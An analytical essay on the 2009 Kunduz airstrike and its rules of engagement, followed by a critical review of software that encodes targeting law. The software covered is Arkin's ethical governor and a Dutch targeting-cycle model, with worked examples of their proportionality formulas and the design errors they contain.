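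The bomber ran low on fuel and left at 00:48. The sergeant asked ISAF headquarters in Kabul for a replacement and learned that he could have one only if Klein declared "troops in contact", which normally means that soldiers are fighting the enemy. No ISAF troops were near the sandbank. Klein made the declaration anyway, citing an "imminent threat", and the sergeant passed it on at 01:04. Two F-15 fighters arrived four minutes later. The Generalbundesanwalt accepts that Klein knew there was no contact in the literal sense and that he assumed headquarters knew this too.

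The pilots repeatedly offered to fly low over the sandbank to scatter the people there. Fischer-Lescano and Kommer count five offers. Klein refused because he believed the people had stayed despite hearing aircraft circle for hours, and because low passes had failed to drive insurgents away before. He also turned down 2,000-pound bombs and a proposal to attack people as they fled. He chose two 500-pound bombs with delayed fuses to reduce the spread of fragments, and the aircraft dropped them at 01:49.

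### Seven calls to one informant

Klein's belief that no civilians were present depended heavily on one informant. He had the captain check with the informant at least seven times, through an interpreter, and each time the informant said that only insurgents were there. The informant's descriptions matched the video so well that Klein thought the informant was watching the sandbank himself.

Fischer-Lescano and Kommer report from the inquiry that the informant was away from the river and relied on his own contacts. Nobody told Klein this. Nobody asked the informant whether there were children at the river, or what he meant by "Taliban", which could have meant fighters or all men of fighting age.

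The match between the informant's report and the video was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The video showed two stuck tankers, smaller vehicles beside them and people moving around, but not who the people were, because the Taliban dressed like everyone else. An informant could therefore describe everything visible from the air correctly and still be wrong about whether civilians were present.

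Klein had other reasons for his belief. The sandbank was at least 850 metres from the nearest village, in an area where the Taliban were strong, and he thought civilians stayed at home at night during Ramadan. Fischer-Lescano and Kommer reply that it is not unusual for people in Afghanistan to be out at night during Ramadan.

### The disputed death toll

The Generalbundesanwalt compared these counts:

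| Origin of the count | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| The informant, ten minutes after the strike | About 70, no civilians | None given |
| Afghan government commission | 69 Taliban, 30 residents | 20 |
| Afghan security forces | 72 Taliban, 30 civilians | 20 |
| A classified report | 74 villagers | 16 |
| A list given to the UN mission | 109, status not given | 33 |
| Documented cases from the victims' lawyer | 113 | 7 |

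The prosecutor estimated that about 50 people were killed or injured, most of them probably Taliban. He based this on the video, which shows 30 to 50 people on the sandbank just before the bombs hit and more than ten running away afterwards. Only about 50 names recur throughout the lists. But the video could have missed people under the vehicles or outside the frame, and some of those who ran may have died later.

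One of the inquiry's three dissenting reports, written by members of the left-wing party Die Linke (2011), cites an Afghan team that counted 113 civilians killed and seven badly injured. The lawyer's documented list has the same figures, so both probably come from one count. According to the team, most of the victims were poor villagers who had come to get petrol for their families.

Nobody is likely to establish the true number. A German team reached the sandbank only at about 12:30 the next day, after residents had removed the bodies, and the prosecutor ruled out exhumations because of local religious and social views. The counts based on interviews are also less reliable because families had good reason not to describe dead relatives as Taliban.

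### What the public knows of rules 421 to 429

The ISAF rules are secret, and the published version of the prosecutor's note leaves out the list of alleged breaches, but Fischer-Lescano and Kommer describe two of the rules. Rule 421 allowed troops to use weapons against an imminent threat in a concrete defensive situation. Rule 429 allowed them to target and kill insurgents outside such a situation if the insurgents were preparing attacks on ISAF or Afghan forces. Under rule 429, troops had to clearly identify the people as insurgents and exclude the possibility that they were civilians.

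Several conditions concerned procedure. ISAF's commander normally held the authority to apply the rules, and a unit leader with the rank of colonel could decide alone only when time was critical. A legal adviser was supposed to take part. Troops also had to give a warning before using weapons, to protect civilians.

It is unclear what rules 422 to 424 permitted. Their numbers place them in series 42, which is titled "attack" in Lin's list of MC 362/1, but Fischer-Lescano and Kommer's summary skips from 421 to 429. The numbers might run in steps from defence to attack, as the letters of Britain's Rule 590 roughly do, but that is a guess and too weak a basis for filling in the missing rules.

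Even the meaning of 421 is uncertain. The German description requires an imminent threat, while the British training slide in Gaston's study excludes imminent attacks, presumably because self-defence already covers them. One of the descriptions may be imprecise, or the two countries may have defined "imminent" differently, as they did with hostile intent in general.

Germany had withheld some of these rules from its own troops until mid-2009. Six days after the strike, a legal adviser at the German operations command wrote to prosecutors in Dresden that Germany currently had no reservations in force with NATO. The adviser added in the letter, *Bomb Drop am 4. September 2009 im Raum KUNDUZ/AFG* (Einsatzführungskommando der Bundeswehr, 2009), that the defence ministry had reissued the soldiers' pocket card on the use of force on 24 July, which was six weeks before Klein gave his order. Software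 would at least have had to record the date of its rules profile, since a profile from the spring could have lacked a rule that German troops had in September.

### Which rule the colonel used

Klein gave two reasons for regarding the tankers as a threat. The Taliban might free them, turn them round and attack the German camp at once, or take them to a Taliban-controlled area and prepare them for a later suicide attack. The first reason fits rule 421 as the Germans described it, and the second fits 429. Klein also expected the bombs to kill Taliban leaders and weaken the insurgency in the province, which also points to 429.

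In their dissenting report to the inquiry, the Social Democrats (SPD) concluded that Klein and the sergeant had not given the attack a clear basis or clearly named any rule to the F-15 pilots. They described 429 as the rule on which the attack was "allegedly" based, and argued that its conditions were not met. Klein had obtained the aircraft by declaring an imminent threat, but the strike was later defended under a rule that did not require one.

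#### The case for an imminent threat

To attack the camp, the Taliban would have had to free a tanker and drive it 7 km. The drive would have taken 14 minutes at an assumed 30 km an hour, but nobody could estimate how long it would take to free a tanker. The tankers had been stuck for nearly seven hours when Klein made his declaration, though towing vehicles were still beside them.

Klein had serious reason to worry. German intelligence had warned in July of a plan to drive vehicle bombs into the camp, and on 25 August a suicide attacker had used a tanker to kill 47 people in Kandahar, according to the Generalbundesanwalt. Only one police post stood between the sandbank and the camp, and most of Klein's combat troops were occupied in another district.

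The tankers, however, had been travelling away from the camp when they got stuck. Fischer-Lescano and Kommer add that the informant later said the insurgents meant to strip the tankers and set them on fire. The prosecutor also found that the Taliban had intended to take the tankers to territory they controlled. Although that finding doesn't show what Klein believed, it makes the threat look serious rather than imminent.

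#### The conditions of rule 429

If the rule was 429, the main problem was identification. The SPD argued that one human source was not enough to identify everyone in a complicated, changing scene as a legitimate target. Klein had applied a stricter standard on 5 April, his first day in command, when he refused to release bombs partly because nobody had clearly identified the enemy. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 6. Sitzung des Verteidigungsausschusses als 1. Untersuchungsausschuss* (2010) records his account of that decision to the inquiry. In September, he thought he had an identification.

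Klein's authority was also in doubt. According to FOCUS Online's *Luftangriff bei Kundus*, NATO's investigators held that only ISAF's commander, the American general Stanley McChrystal, could have ordered the bombing. The SPD thought the power to release an offensive attack could pass at most to task force commanders, not to Klein, who led a provincial reconstruction team. The exception for colonels in time-critical situations might have covered him, but he was back in the command post by 00:25 and gave the order at about 01:40. He therefore had about 75 minutes to call a superior or the legal adviser, who was in the same camp.

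The parties disagreed about why no adviser was there. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Kurzprotokoll der 57. Sitzung des Verteidigungsausschusses als 1. Untersuchungsausschuss* (2011), the minutes of a late session on lessons from the strike, the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) blame the cramped command post, which had no room for Klein's usual staff. The Greens reply that Klein himself had said he did not want to wake his staff. The SPD considers a borrowed command post no excuse for leaving out the lawyer.

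Klein's testimony suggests that army doctrine and training also influenced him. He quoted the German army's leadership manual, which warns soldiers that failing to act can weigh more heavily on them than a mistaken action. He also said he had been trained to act first and report afterwards. That habit suits a firefight, but it conflicts with a rule that requires a superior's approval beforehand.

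### Breach of the rules and breach of the law

The governing parties, which held the majority on the inquiry, called the strike militarily inappropriate and attributed this to what Klein knew about events on the sandbank. They did not deny that he had broken rules. Their spokesman said the ISAF commander's report had already listed the breaches and that military leaders had responded to them. Blechschmidt had reported the same finding from ISAF's investigation in *Gegen Einsatzregeln verstoßen*, soon after it reached Berlin.

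The Generalbundesanwalt nevertheless found no crime. In the prosecutor's view, ISAF's rules were internal instructions, which ISAF had made stricter than the law to give civilians more protection, and a soldier could break them without acting unlawfully. Baron and Ducheine (2010), two Dutch military officers, write that tightening the rules in this way is especially relevant in a counterinsurgency such as ISAF's.

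The war crime charge required Klein to have been certain that the attack would cause excessive harm to civilians. He expected none, so the charge failed. The prosecutor found that his order met the definition of murder under ordinary German law, because he had knowingly caused deaths with a weapon dangerous to the public, but that the law of armed conflict justified it. The note goes further, arguing that even several dozen expected civilian deaths would not have been excessive, given the value of destroying the fuel and killing Taliban leaders.

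Fischer-Lescano and Kommer instead ask whether the strike was objectively unlawful, whatever Klein believed, so they give more weight to what he could have found out. They say any unbiased viewer of the video could see about 100 people around the tankers, with vehicles constantly arriving. The prosecutor, who could study still images, counted 30 to 50 people immediately before the strike. The counts may differ partly because the crowd changed during the night.

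Abdul Hanan, an Afghan who lost two sons in the strike, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had not investigated their deaths effectively. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the court's Grand Chamber unanimously found that the investigation had met the requirements of the right to life. It did not decide whether the strike was lawful or which ISAF rule applied.

It is therefore consistent to say that Klein broke ISAF's rules, committed no crime and was adequately investigated. A program that enforced the profile would have checked only compliance with ISAF's rules, so it could have blocked an attack that the prosecutor later found lawful.

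### Running the night through a machine-readable rule

Suppose ISAF had stored its rules as data, and no aircraft could drop a bomb until a form had passed every check. The table shows this form filled in from that night's records, using the conditions described by Fischer-Lescano and Kommer and by the SPD.

| Field | Entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule number | None clearly named | Incomplete |
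| Releasing authority | Colonel leading a reconstruction team | Under 429, sent to a higher commander unless time is critical |
| Legal adviser | None | Blocked until someone adds a name |
| Friendly forces | Afghan coordination office did not answer | Flagged |
| Warning | Low pass refused | Blocked unless an exception applies |
| Imminent threat | Yes | Passed |
| Civilians present | No | Passed |

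The form would have helped with the first three fields. Klein would have had to choose between rules 421 and 429 before the attack, and choosing 429 would have sent the request to someone with more authority. He had time to wake the lawyer, and the SPD thought the lawyer would very probably have cleared up the confusion over the rules. Even if the strike had gone ahead, investigators would have known at once which rule Klein had invoked, instead of searching the 164 folders the defence ministry sent to the prosecutor.

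But Klein could also have entered 421, ticked "time critical" and repeated that there was an imminent threat. He had already done something similar that night. Kabul's demand for "troops in contact" worked like a compulsory field, and 16 minutes after the bomber left, Klein supplied the entry needed to get new aircraft. The check was applied exactly as written, but it didn't prevent him from getting them.

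Part of the fault was in the design of that field. As Fischer-Lescano and Kommer describe the rules, close air support was available either for troops in contact or for an imminent threat. If K means contact and T means an imminent threat, the condition was

K ∨ T.

Kabul received one label for both K and T. With separate fields, Klein would have entered "no" for K and "yes" for T, and an officer in Kabul could have asked what the threat was. The software could also have shown that the tankers had not moved since the evening, but it could not have determined whether T was true.

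#### False entries

Leaving aside its other conditions, rule 429 permits an attack only if no civilians are present, but the program can check only the value someone enters for whether there are any. At Kunduz civilians were present, but the value was "false". The program would have allowed the attack even with a correct mathematical proof that its code matched the rule.

Asking again did not help much. Suppose, with an invented figure, that the informant had a 20 per cent chance of wrongly reporting no civilians when some were there. If seven independent informants each had that chance, the probability that all of them would be wrong is

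0.2⁷ ≈ 0.000013,

or about one in 78,000. If one informant repeats the same mistake seven times, the probability stays at 0.2. Software should therefore count sources rather than answers, and it should ask where each source got its information. Had the form required the informant's location, someone might have discovered that he was not at the river.

Under a two-source requirement, an officer could have entered the informant and the video, which agreed with each other, although the video did not show who was a civilian. The form would also have to require the officer to state what each source had established. The sergeant's report that the crew had seen weapons would still have met that requirement, even if it was wrong.

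The low pass might have been a better check than another report. Fischer-Lescano and Kommer explain that the pilots wanted to warn the people below and get a more accurate picture. Villagers collecting petrol would probably have run. Klein expected nobody to leave, and a low pass would have tested that belief, but it would also have warned the Taliban leaders. A form could require such a test whenever the claim that no civilians are present depends on a single source.

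Stricter checks put troops at risk if the threat is real. Had the Taliban freed a tanker and driven it into the camp before a general approved the form, investigators would have asked why software had stopped the colonel from defending his troops. A member of the Free Democrats, one of the governing parties, praised the committee for resisting the temptation to demand more remote control of commanders.

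ISAF could have removed one reason for the false declaration without restricting Klein's right to defend the camp. He feared losing sight of the tankers when the bomber left, and Kabul offered a replacement only for troops in contact. If ISAF had created a separate request for a surveillance aircraft with no authority to drop bombs, Klein could have made that request at 00:48 without claiming that his troops were in a fight.

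## The ethical governor, 2009, and a model of the targeting cycle, 2022

In 2009, the year of the Kunduz strike, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan of the Georgia Institute of Technology published *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, which describes a prototype that automatically ran such checks before a robot could fire. They took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. The US Army Research Office paid for the work.

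The ethical governor permits, modifies or blocks lethal actions proposed by the robot's controller. It does not look for targets itself. Researchers generally credit it as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine, according to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018). It is now a historical system, with hand-written logic and simulated sensors.

### The format of a constraint

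The governor stores each rule as a record called a constraint. The table shows the fields and the published example, a ban on attacking cultural property.

| Field | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Source of the rule | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether the rule applies on this mission | Active |
| Short description | Label for the operator | Cultural proximity prohibition |
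| Full description | Text of the law or ROE | No attacks on cultural property, such as buildings for religion, art or science |
| Classification | Sorts constraints into classes | Missing |
| Logical form | Condition that the program evaluates | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

"Discriminated" means the robot has identified the target as an enemy. The two descriptions and the origin only help people understand why the governor blocked or allowed an attack.

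The "active" field suits a compendium because a programmer could store every measure and activate only those in the profile. A commander could then release a retained measure by changing one value, but that requires a working radio link. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes an architecture for keeping autonomous systems within the law, points out that a military system may have to act without one.

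Constraints from the law of war and the standing ROE go into long-term memory, and those for a particular mission go into short-term memory. Changing the long-term memory requires a special "two-key" permission, so a commander can load a new profile without being able to disable the legal constraints.

In the example, the logical form does not match the description. The description prohibits attacks on cultural property, while the logical form prohibits attacks on any enemy near it. The description might allow an aircraft to hit a tank parked beside a museum if it could spare the museum, but the logical form would not. The logical form is safer for museums, but an operator who read only the description would expect the program to apply a different rule. The constraint also does not specify how close counts as "near".

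### The condition for lethal action

The governor sorts its constraints into two sets. The forbidding set contains prohibitions from the law and the ROE, and the obligating set contains duties to use lethal force, which come only from the ROE.

Let f₁ to fₘ be the conditions of the active prohibitions and o₁ to oₙ those of the active obligations. Let W mean that someone has authorised lethal force, that military necessity exists and that a person has assumed responsibility. Let λ be the robot's certainty about the target's identity, τ the minimum certainty for the mission, and Q the statement that an acceptable weapon and release position exist. The governor permits an attack if

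W ∧ (λ ≥ τ) ∧ ¬(f₁ ∨ … ∨ fₘ) ∧ (o₁ ∨ … ∨ oₙ) ∧ Q.

Any true prohibition blocks the attack, and the obligating set is satisfied if at least one obligation is true. If the governor blocks an attack, the aircraft continues its mission, and the governor reports the constraint responsible so that the software or a commander can replan.

A separate program covers the condition on responsibility. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype that advises people about their responsibility before a mission starts.

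The fixed threshold τ is a simplification. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) observes that abstract discussions tend to treat the certainty needed for an attack as a particular threshold. In practice, an officer who is 80 per cent sure that a vehicle is a target might attack it if it is alone in a desert but not if it is in a market. The governor's threshold can differ between classes of target, but mission planners set it before they know what will be near the target.

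### Obligations instead of permissions

Unlike the Sanremo Handbook, the governor has no category for permissions. It allows lethal force only if the ROE require it, so a permission to attack, ¬O(¬a), is not enough without an obligation to attack, O(a).

If a programmer loaded a profile containing only permissions and prohibitions, the obligating set would be empty and the robot would never fire. To make the robot fire, the programmer would have to rewrite a permission such as the Handbook's rule 30 A as "declared hostile forces must be attacked". The published simulation has a constraint of this kind, "Enemy convoys must be engaged".

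The change matters less within the governor than it seems to. The governor only reviews attacks that the controller proposes, so an obligation works there much like a permission. But in the simulation, the controller proposes to attack every enemy target it identifies, and no part of the system can decide against a permitted attack for other reasons. A human commander with permission to attack a convoy might let it pass because it was retreating, or because the attack would give away the aircraft's position.

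Requiring an obligation has the advantage of a restrictive default, since the robot holds its fire if the ROE do not mention a target. A programmer could keep that default and restore the missing category by requiring a permission instead. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an undated paper from 2024 or later by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, does list permissions beside prohibitions and obligations when describing the laws of war.

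Two other features of the governor would cause problems with a full profile. It reviews only lethal action, so it could not enforce the guard vessel's rule 53 A on approaching other craft. It also gives every prohibition priority over every obligation, so rule 31 A in the guard vessel's profile could block self-defence.

### The search for a weapon and a release position

An attack that satisfies the constraints still has to pass a test of proportionality, meaning that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. The governor searches for a way to attack as follows:

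1. Select the weapon most likely to neutralise the target.
2. Find the positions from which the aircraft could release it successfully, and discard any that would violate a prohibition.
3. Estimate the "carnage" from each remaining position and keep the position with the least. Carnage combines damage to buildings with casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly forces.
4. If that amount is acceptable for this target, use this weapon and position.
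5. Otherwise, try the next most effective weapon. If none is left, block the attack.

A table sets how much collateral damage is acceptable for each target, based on the target's military necessity from 1 to 5. Level 1 allows no collateral damage, level 2 allows low damage, levels 3 and 4 medium, and level 5 high. Arkin and colleagues call these values purely hypothetical.

The table makes proportionality easy to compute, but it sets no upper limit on civilian harm at level 5. Under the law, harm to civilians can be excessive however valuable the target is. In the prototype, whoever assigned level 5 to a target would in effect disable the proportionality test.

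The published algorithm also contains a slip. The surrounding text makes clear that step 4 should test the lowest carnage found, but as printed it tests the carnage from the last position examined. A program that followed it literally would sometimes reject a weapon that had an acceptable position.

### From input to decision: the convoy

Arkin and colleagues tried the governor in MissionLab, a program for planning and simulating robot missions. In one scenario, a drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12s, which are 500-pound bombs, the size Klein chose at Kunduz. The process runs like this:

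1. **Input.** The drone finds an enemy convoy inside a "kill zone", an area where the mission allows attacks. A hospital stands to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The controller proposes an attack.
2. **Evidence.** The governor converts data from the sensors and the mission plan into statements such as "the target is within the kill zone".
3. **Prohibitions.** None applies, because the convoy is inside the zone and is neither a hospital nor near a cultural landmark.
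4. **Obligations.** The rule that enemy convoys must be engaged applies.
5. **Weapon.** The bomb has a 90 per cent chance of neutralising a small convoy, against 20 per cent for a Hellfire and 2 per cent for a chain gun, so the search starts with the bomb. One release position would damage the hospital, which a prohibition rules out. Others would damage the apartment building, which is too much harm for a target of this importance.
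6. **Decision.** The governor finds a position that spares both buildings and permits the attack, although the bomb may kill the people in the taxi.

In a second scenario, enemy soldiers gather for a funeral in a cemetery inside another kill zone. The governor counts the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocks the attack at step 3.

The result for the taxi depends on the order of the search. In the prototype's data, a Hellfire harms civilians only within 20 feet, so it might have spared the taxi. If each of the four missiles had an independent 20 per cent chance, the chance that at least one would succeed is

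1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59.

A commander would have to decide whether to accept 59 per cent instead of 90 per cent for the sake of the people in the taxi. The governor never compares the two options, because it stops at the first acceptable weapon. This fits badly with the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of "double intention", which Arkin and colleagues meant the governor to follow. The principle requires an attacker to try to reduce harm to civilians and to accept some disadvantage in doing so.

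A strike that spares a building can also harm the people in it. The bomb damages structures within 500 feet but harms civilians within 2,000 feet. An apartment building 600 feet away would therefore count as undamaged, although all its residents would be inside the casualty radius. The governor estimates civilian casualties separately, so the result depends on the assumptions used for how many people are in the building and how well the walls protect them.

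### What the simulation took for granted

Both scenarios begin after the drone has correctly identified the enemy. Arkin and colleagues state that accurate identification despite the fog of war is "a major assumption of this research". They believed it would become possible, and they designed the governor to act on the information once a robot had it. This is a reasonable way to divide an engineering problem, but the governor would not have corrected the mistake at Kunduz, which was an error of identification.

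The simulation also supplied the locations of the buildings, the effects of the weapons and the importance of the target. The researchers had not yet chosen a method for updating an identification with outside intelligence. If enemies surrender or are wounded, the algorithm has the robot ask friendly forces to take them prisoner, but neither scenario uses this branch. Neither scenario includes a false identification or civilians who walk into the area after a weapon is released. The researchers did not compare the governor's decisions in either scenario with those of officers or military lawyers. *Ethical Robots*, an article in Communications of the ACM, found it unclear when, if ever, the US Defense Department would use the system.

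Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons would not comply with the law of armed conflict, as Hollis (2017) notes. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), which proposes a different control system for such weapons, makes a narrower objection. It argues that military necessity should not be encoded in a weapon. The person who sends the weapon out should already have established that necessity, and retains the moral and legal responsibility.

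Arkin gives a partial answer in a paper for the United Nations. He says commanders define the mission for a robot as they do for a soldier, and both must then follow the ROE and the law. The prototype's governor likewise receives the level of necessity from outside. The disagreement is over whether software may then weigh that number against civilian lives. The governor does so for every target, using a table that its designers made up.

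### The targeting cycle as a series of legal tests

Thirteen years later, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, researchers in law and computer science based in the Netherlands, started from the way commanders plan attacks. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* sets out the structure of a hypothetical system. They presented it at COINE 2022, a workshop on norms and organisations for groups of software agents. International humanitarian law is another name for the law of armed conflict.

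The 2022 model condenses US and NATO practice into a cycle of six steps and attaches legal tests to most of them. It has modules with defined inputs and outputs, whereas the Sanremo Handbook's targeting checklist has yes-or-no questions for a person to answer.

| Step | What happens | Legal tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal analysis | The commander works out what higher command wants | None |
| 2. Target analysis | Staff identify possible targets | Is each a military objective? Would a similar target put fewer civilians at risk? |
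| 3. Capability analysis | Staff compare weapons and methods | Proportionality, minimising harm, no illegal weapons |
| 4. Capability assignment | The commander matches weapons to targets | Repeat the earlier tests; warn civilians if this would not ruin the attack |
| 5. Execution | The unit attacks | Cancel before the point of no return if an assumption no longer holds |
| 6. Assessment | Staff measure the effects | Look into violations and prevent repetition |

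The model has two parts. The first lists possible attacks, predicts their results and scores each result. It may use neural networks, whose reasoning is hard to inspect. The second part uses explicit logic to apply the legal tests to the scores, so an investigator can see which tests an attack passed or failed. Kwik and colleagues defend this split by arguing that the law requires transparency in the tests but leaves the weighing of advantage and harm largely to the commander's judgement.

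The 2022 model leaves out ROE because each state has its own policies, and its developers expect armed forces to add them later. A ban on a type of ammunition could easily go on the model's list of forbidden weapon parameters, and a limit on expected civilian casualties could be one of its thresholds. A permission would have no effect, however, because any attack that passes every test is already available. The model therefore permits attacks by default, whereas the governor blocks any attack that no rule requires.

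### Proportionality as a ratio

Let MA(d) be the military advantage expected from decision d, which covers the target, the weapon and the method of attack. Let IH(d) be the incidental harm to civilians. The decision is proportionate if

IH(d) / MA(d) ≤ p,

where p is the highest acceptable ratio of harm to advantage. To minimise harm, the system then selects the decision d* for which

IH(d*) / MA(d*) < IH(d) / MA(d)

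for every other decision d.

To see how the two tests work together, suppose p is 0.5 and the commander wants an advantage of at least 30 (both numbers are invented).

| Option | Advantage | Harm | Ratio | Proportionate? | Lowest ratio? | Meets the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb the middle of the convoy | 90 | 54 | 0.60 | No | No | Yes |
| Bomb from another direction | 80 | 16 | 0.20 | Yes | No | Yes |
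| Fire a missile | 40 | 12 | 0.30 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hit the last vehicle on an empty road | 10 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes | No |

No option passes every test. Only the attack on the last vehicle passes the minimisation test, because it has the lowest ratio, but its advantage is too small to meet the commander's goal. The model therefore finds no lawful attack that meets the goal, even though two other options are proportionate and would meet it. This error leads to no attack rather than an unlawful one, and a programmer could fix it by removing options that miss the goal before looking for the lowest ratio.

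With that fix, the model would select bombing from another direction, even though the missile would do less harm, because the test ranks options by the ratio of harm to military advantage. Kwik and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the law doesn't require commanders to take a precaution that sacrifices too much military advantage. Their argument is fair here, because using the missile would sacrifice half the advantage to avoid a quarter of the harm.

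The ratio gives worse answers when options differ greatly in scale. An attack with an advantage of 1,000 and harm of 90 has a ratio of 0.09, so it ranks above one with an advantage of 10 and harm of 1, whose ratio is 0.1. Even if the smaller attack were enough for the commander's purpose, the model would select the one that does ninety times the harm, so "minimising harm" is a misleading name for this test.

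The third main test comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. If several targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that puts civilians in least danger. The paper's formula selects target x over target y if their advantages are similar and attacking x does less harm, and otherwise selects y. When the advantages differ, it therefore selects whichever target comes second. The treaty rule does not apply in that case, so the program should leave the choice to the other tests.

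### Who supplies the values

The formulas only work if advantage and harm are numbers that a program can compare. Kwik and colleagues propose that human annotators score the possible results of attacks for each value, such as the lives of civilians. A machine learning model trained on these scores would then predict scores for unlabelled results. The commander's goals are expressed as minimum scores. The paper gives no figure for p, which determines how much harm is excessive.

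Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, developed the design further and added a second option, calculating the score by formula from facts such as the weapon and the number of civilians nearby. They admit that people would disagree over many scores. All commanders would prefer five civilian deaths to ten, but they might not agree on whether destroying a museum with its art is worse than destroying a hotel with guests inside. If an enemy's high command were meeting in one of them, reasonable commanders might differ over whether to attack.

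The legal test is whether a reasonable attacker could have reached the decision, which allows a range of answers, while a trained model gives only one. If half the annotators give a result a harm score of 20 and the other half give it 80, a model that learns the average will predict 50, which none of them chose. The armed forces would also have to decide whether the annotators should be officers, lawyers or people who live where the weapon will be used.

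#### Uncertain results

The 2023 version also takes account of uncertainty. For each decision it multiplies the score of every likely result by the probability of that result and adds them up:

ev(d) = Σ P(r | s, d) · v(r),

where r is a result, s is the situation and v(r) is the score. Results whose probability is below a threshold drop out. If the threshold were 2 per cent, the calculation would ignore a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 people.

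This version replaces harm with a score for the wellbeing of civilians, which Zurek and colleagues define as inversely proportional to harm. Taken literally, this produces a strange result. Let the score be 100 divided by the number of deaths. An attack that will certainly kill two people scores 50. An attack with an even chance of killing one person or 100 people scores

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1 = 50.5,

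so the model prefers it, although it would kill about 50 people on average. They may only have meant that the score falls as harm rises, but a programmer would need to know which kind of scale to use.

The new proportionality formula also appears to contain an error. If Civ is the civilian score, equal to k divided by harm for some constant k, the original test becomes

MA × Civ ≥ k / p.

The published formula is instead MA ≤ p × Civ, which makes an attack harder to justify as its advantage increases. With p at 1 and a civilian score of 50, an attack with an advantage of 40 would pass and one with an advantage of 60 would fail, even though both do the same harm. This is probably a slip, since the text describes the test correctly, but a tool that verified the code against the formula would accept the wrong behaviour.

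#### Objections and replies

Zurek and colleagues answer the most common objection, that no machine can make the judgements targeting law requires, by arguing that a commander need not delegate all of them. An armed force could use only the module for minimising harm, or use the proportionality module for advice. They also agree that the hardest problem is scoring advantage and harm rather than the logic, and they call this scoring the most controversial part of their approach.

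Zurek and colleagues offer two solutions to that problem. A commander could supply the scores for each attack, or the system could produce them. If the system produced them, people would still influence the scores indirectly, through the formulas they wrote or the examples they labelled. Zurek and colleagues leave open whether this amounts to human control. It would be weak control, because an annotator who scored a photograph of a damaged hotel two years before an attack would know nothing about that attack.

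Like the governor, the model relies on something else to identify the targets. Zurek and colleagues also take the function that filters out unlawful targets as given. They expected such software to be feasible soon for some tasks, such as telling military aircraft from civilian ones, but thought it would be much harder to recognise a civilian who is taking part in the fighting.

*Programmed to Obey* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons could conflict with the humanitarian spirit of the law even if they complied with every rule. Better software would not remove this objection. Zurek and colleagues assume that the legal rules already reflect the relevant ethical considerations, so their model does not address it.

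They criticise Arkin's work for focusing on morality more than law and for offering no way to connect the governor to systems that learn from data. The second criticism is stronger, because the governor's prohibitions came largely from the law of war and the ROE, while its logic was entirely hand-written.

### Later versions, up to 2026

The governor's first new use was in medicine. Arkin described an "intervening" governor for health care in an interview with Robohub. The 2017 version monitored conversations between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* reports that it kept the basic architecture but used a simpler rule-based system. Other researchers worked on proving that such programs do what their designers intend. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) found little earlier work on verifying ethical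 principles in practical autonomous systems.

By 2026, governors combined learned estimates with explicit rules, much as the Dutch model had proposed, though the two examples here do not control weapons. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) combines a continuous risk estimate with a check of symbolic rules for robots that handle objects. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) enforces social, legal and ethical rules of the kind that Getir Yaman and colleagues checked before deployment, but does so while the machine is running.

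Another 2026 paper, *Mechanical Conscience*, points out that governors judge single actions or short plans, and proposes a running total of how far a machine has departed from acceptable behaviour. If a drone attacked ten convoys and killed the occupants of one taxi each time, the 2009 governor could approve every attack separately. The law also judges proportionality one attack at a time, so the attacks would not necessarily be unlawful, but a commander might want to limit the total.

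Work on proportionality has mostly been limited to simulations and papers. *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022) reports an experimental verification of a formal model. *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* (2024) is a position paper that returns to the problem of uncertain results.

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a person and an AI adviser assessing proportionality together. In one result, the AI gains authority slowly and the proportionality score stays just above zero. In another, the military advantage turns sharply negative while the expected harm stays high. But the model's measure of military advantage depends partly on how much authority the AI has. The legal test concerns what an attack would achieve, which should not change with who assessed it.

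Researchers have also begun to measure behaviour instead of encoding the law. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests large language models' targeting decisions against the legal rules. In December 2024, DARPA (2024), the US military's research agency, announced seven contracts under a programme called ASIMOV to develop numerical benchmarks for the ethics of autonomous weapons. The programme does not build weapons. Its manager said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

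The paper by Arkin and colleagues that lists permissions comes from DARPA-funded work with the defence company Lockheed Martin. It reuses the convoy, the hospital and the taxi from 2009 to test other systems. The researchers plan to simulate many variations of the scene and score each weapon system on legal compliance. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean better performance. A letter can mark abilities beyond what the law requires, such as A for double intention. The tests will include how well a system senses its targets, which the 2009 simulation took for granted.

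Kwik, first author on the 2022 model, still considers the translation a problem. In *Risks to IHL Compliance*, from a June 2026 conference in Brussels, Kwik (2026) warned that the law's principles are abstract and that many developers lack the legal expertise to turn them into concrete specifications. Possible results include poor investments and features that do not comply with the law.

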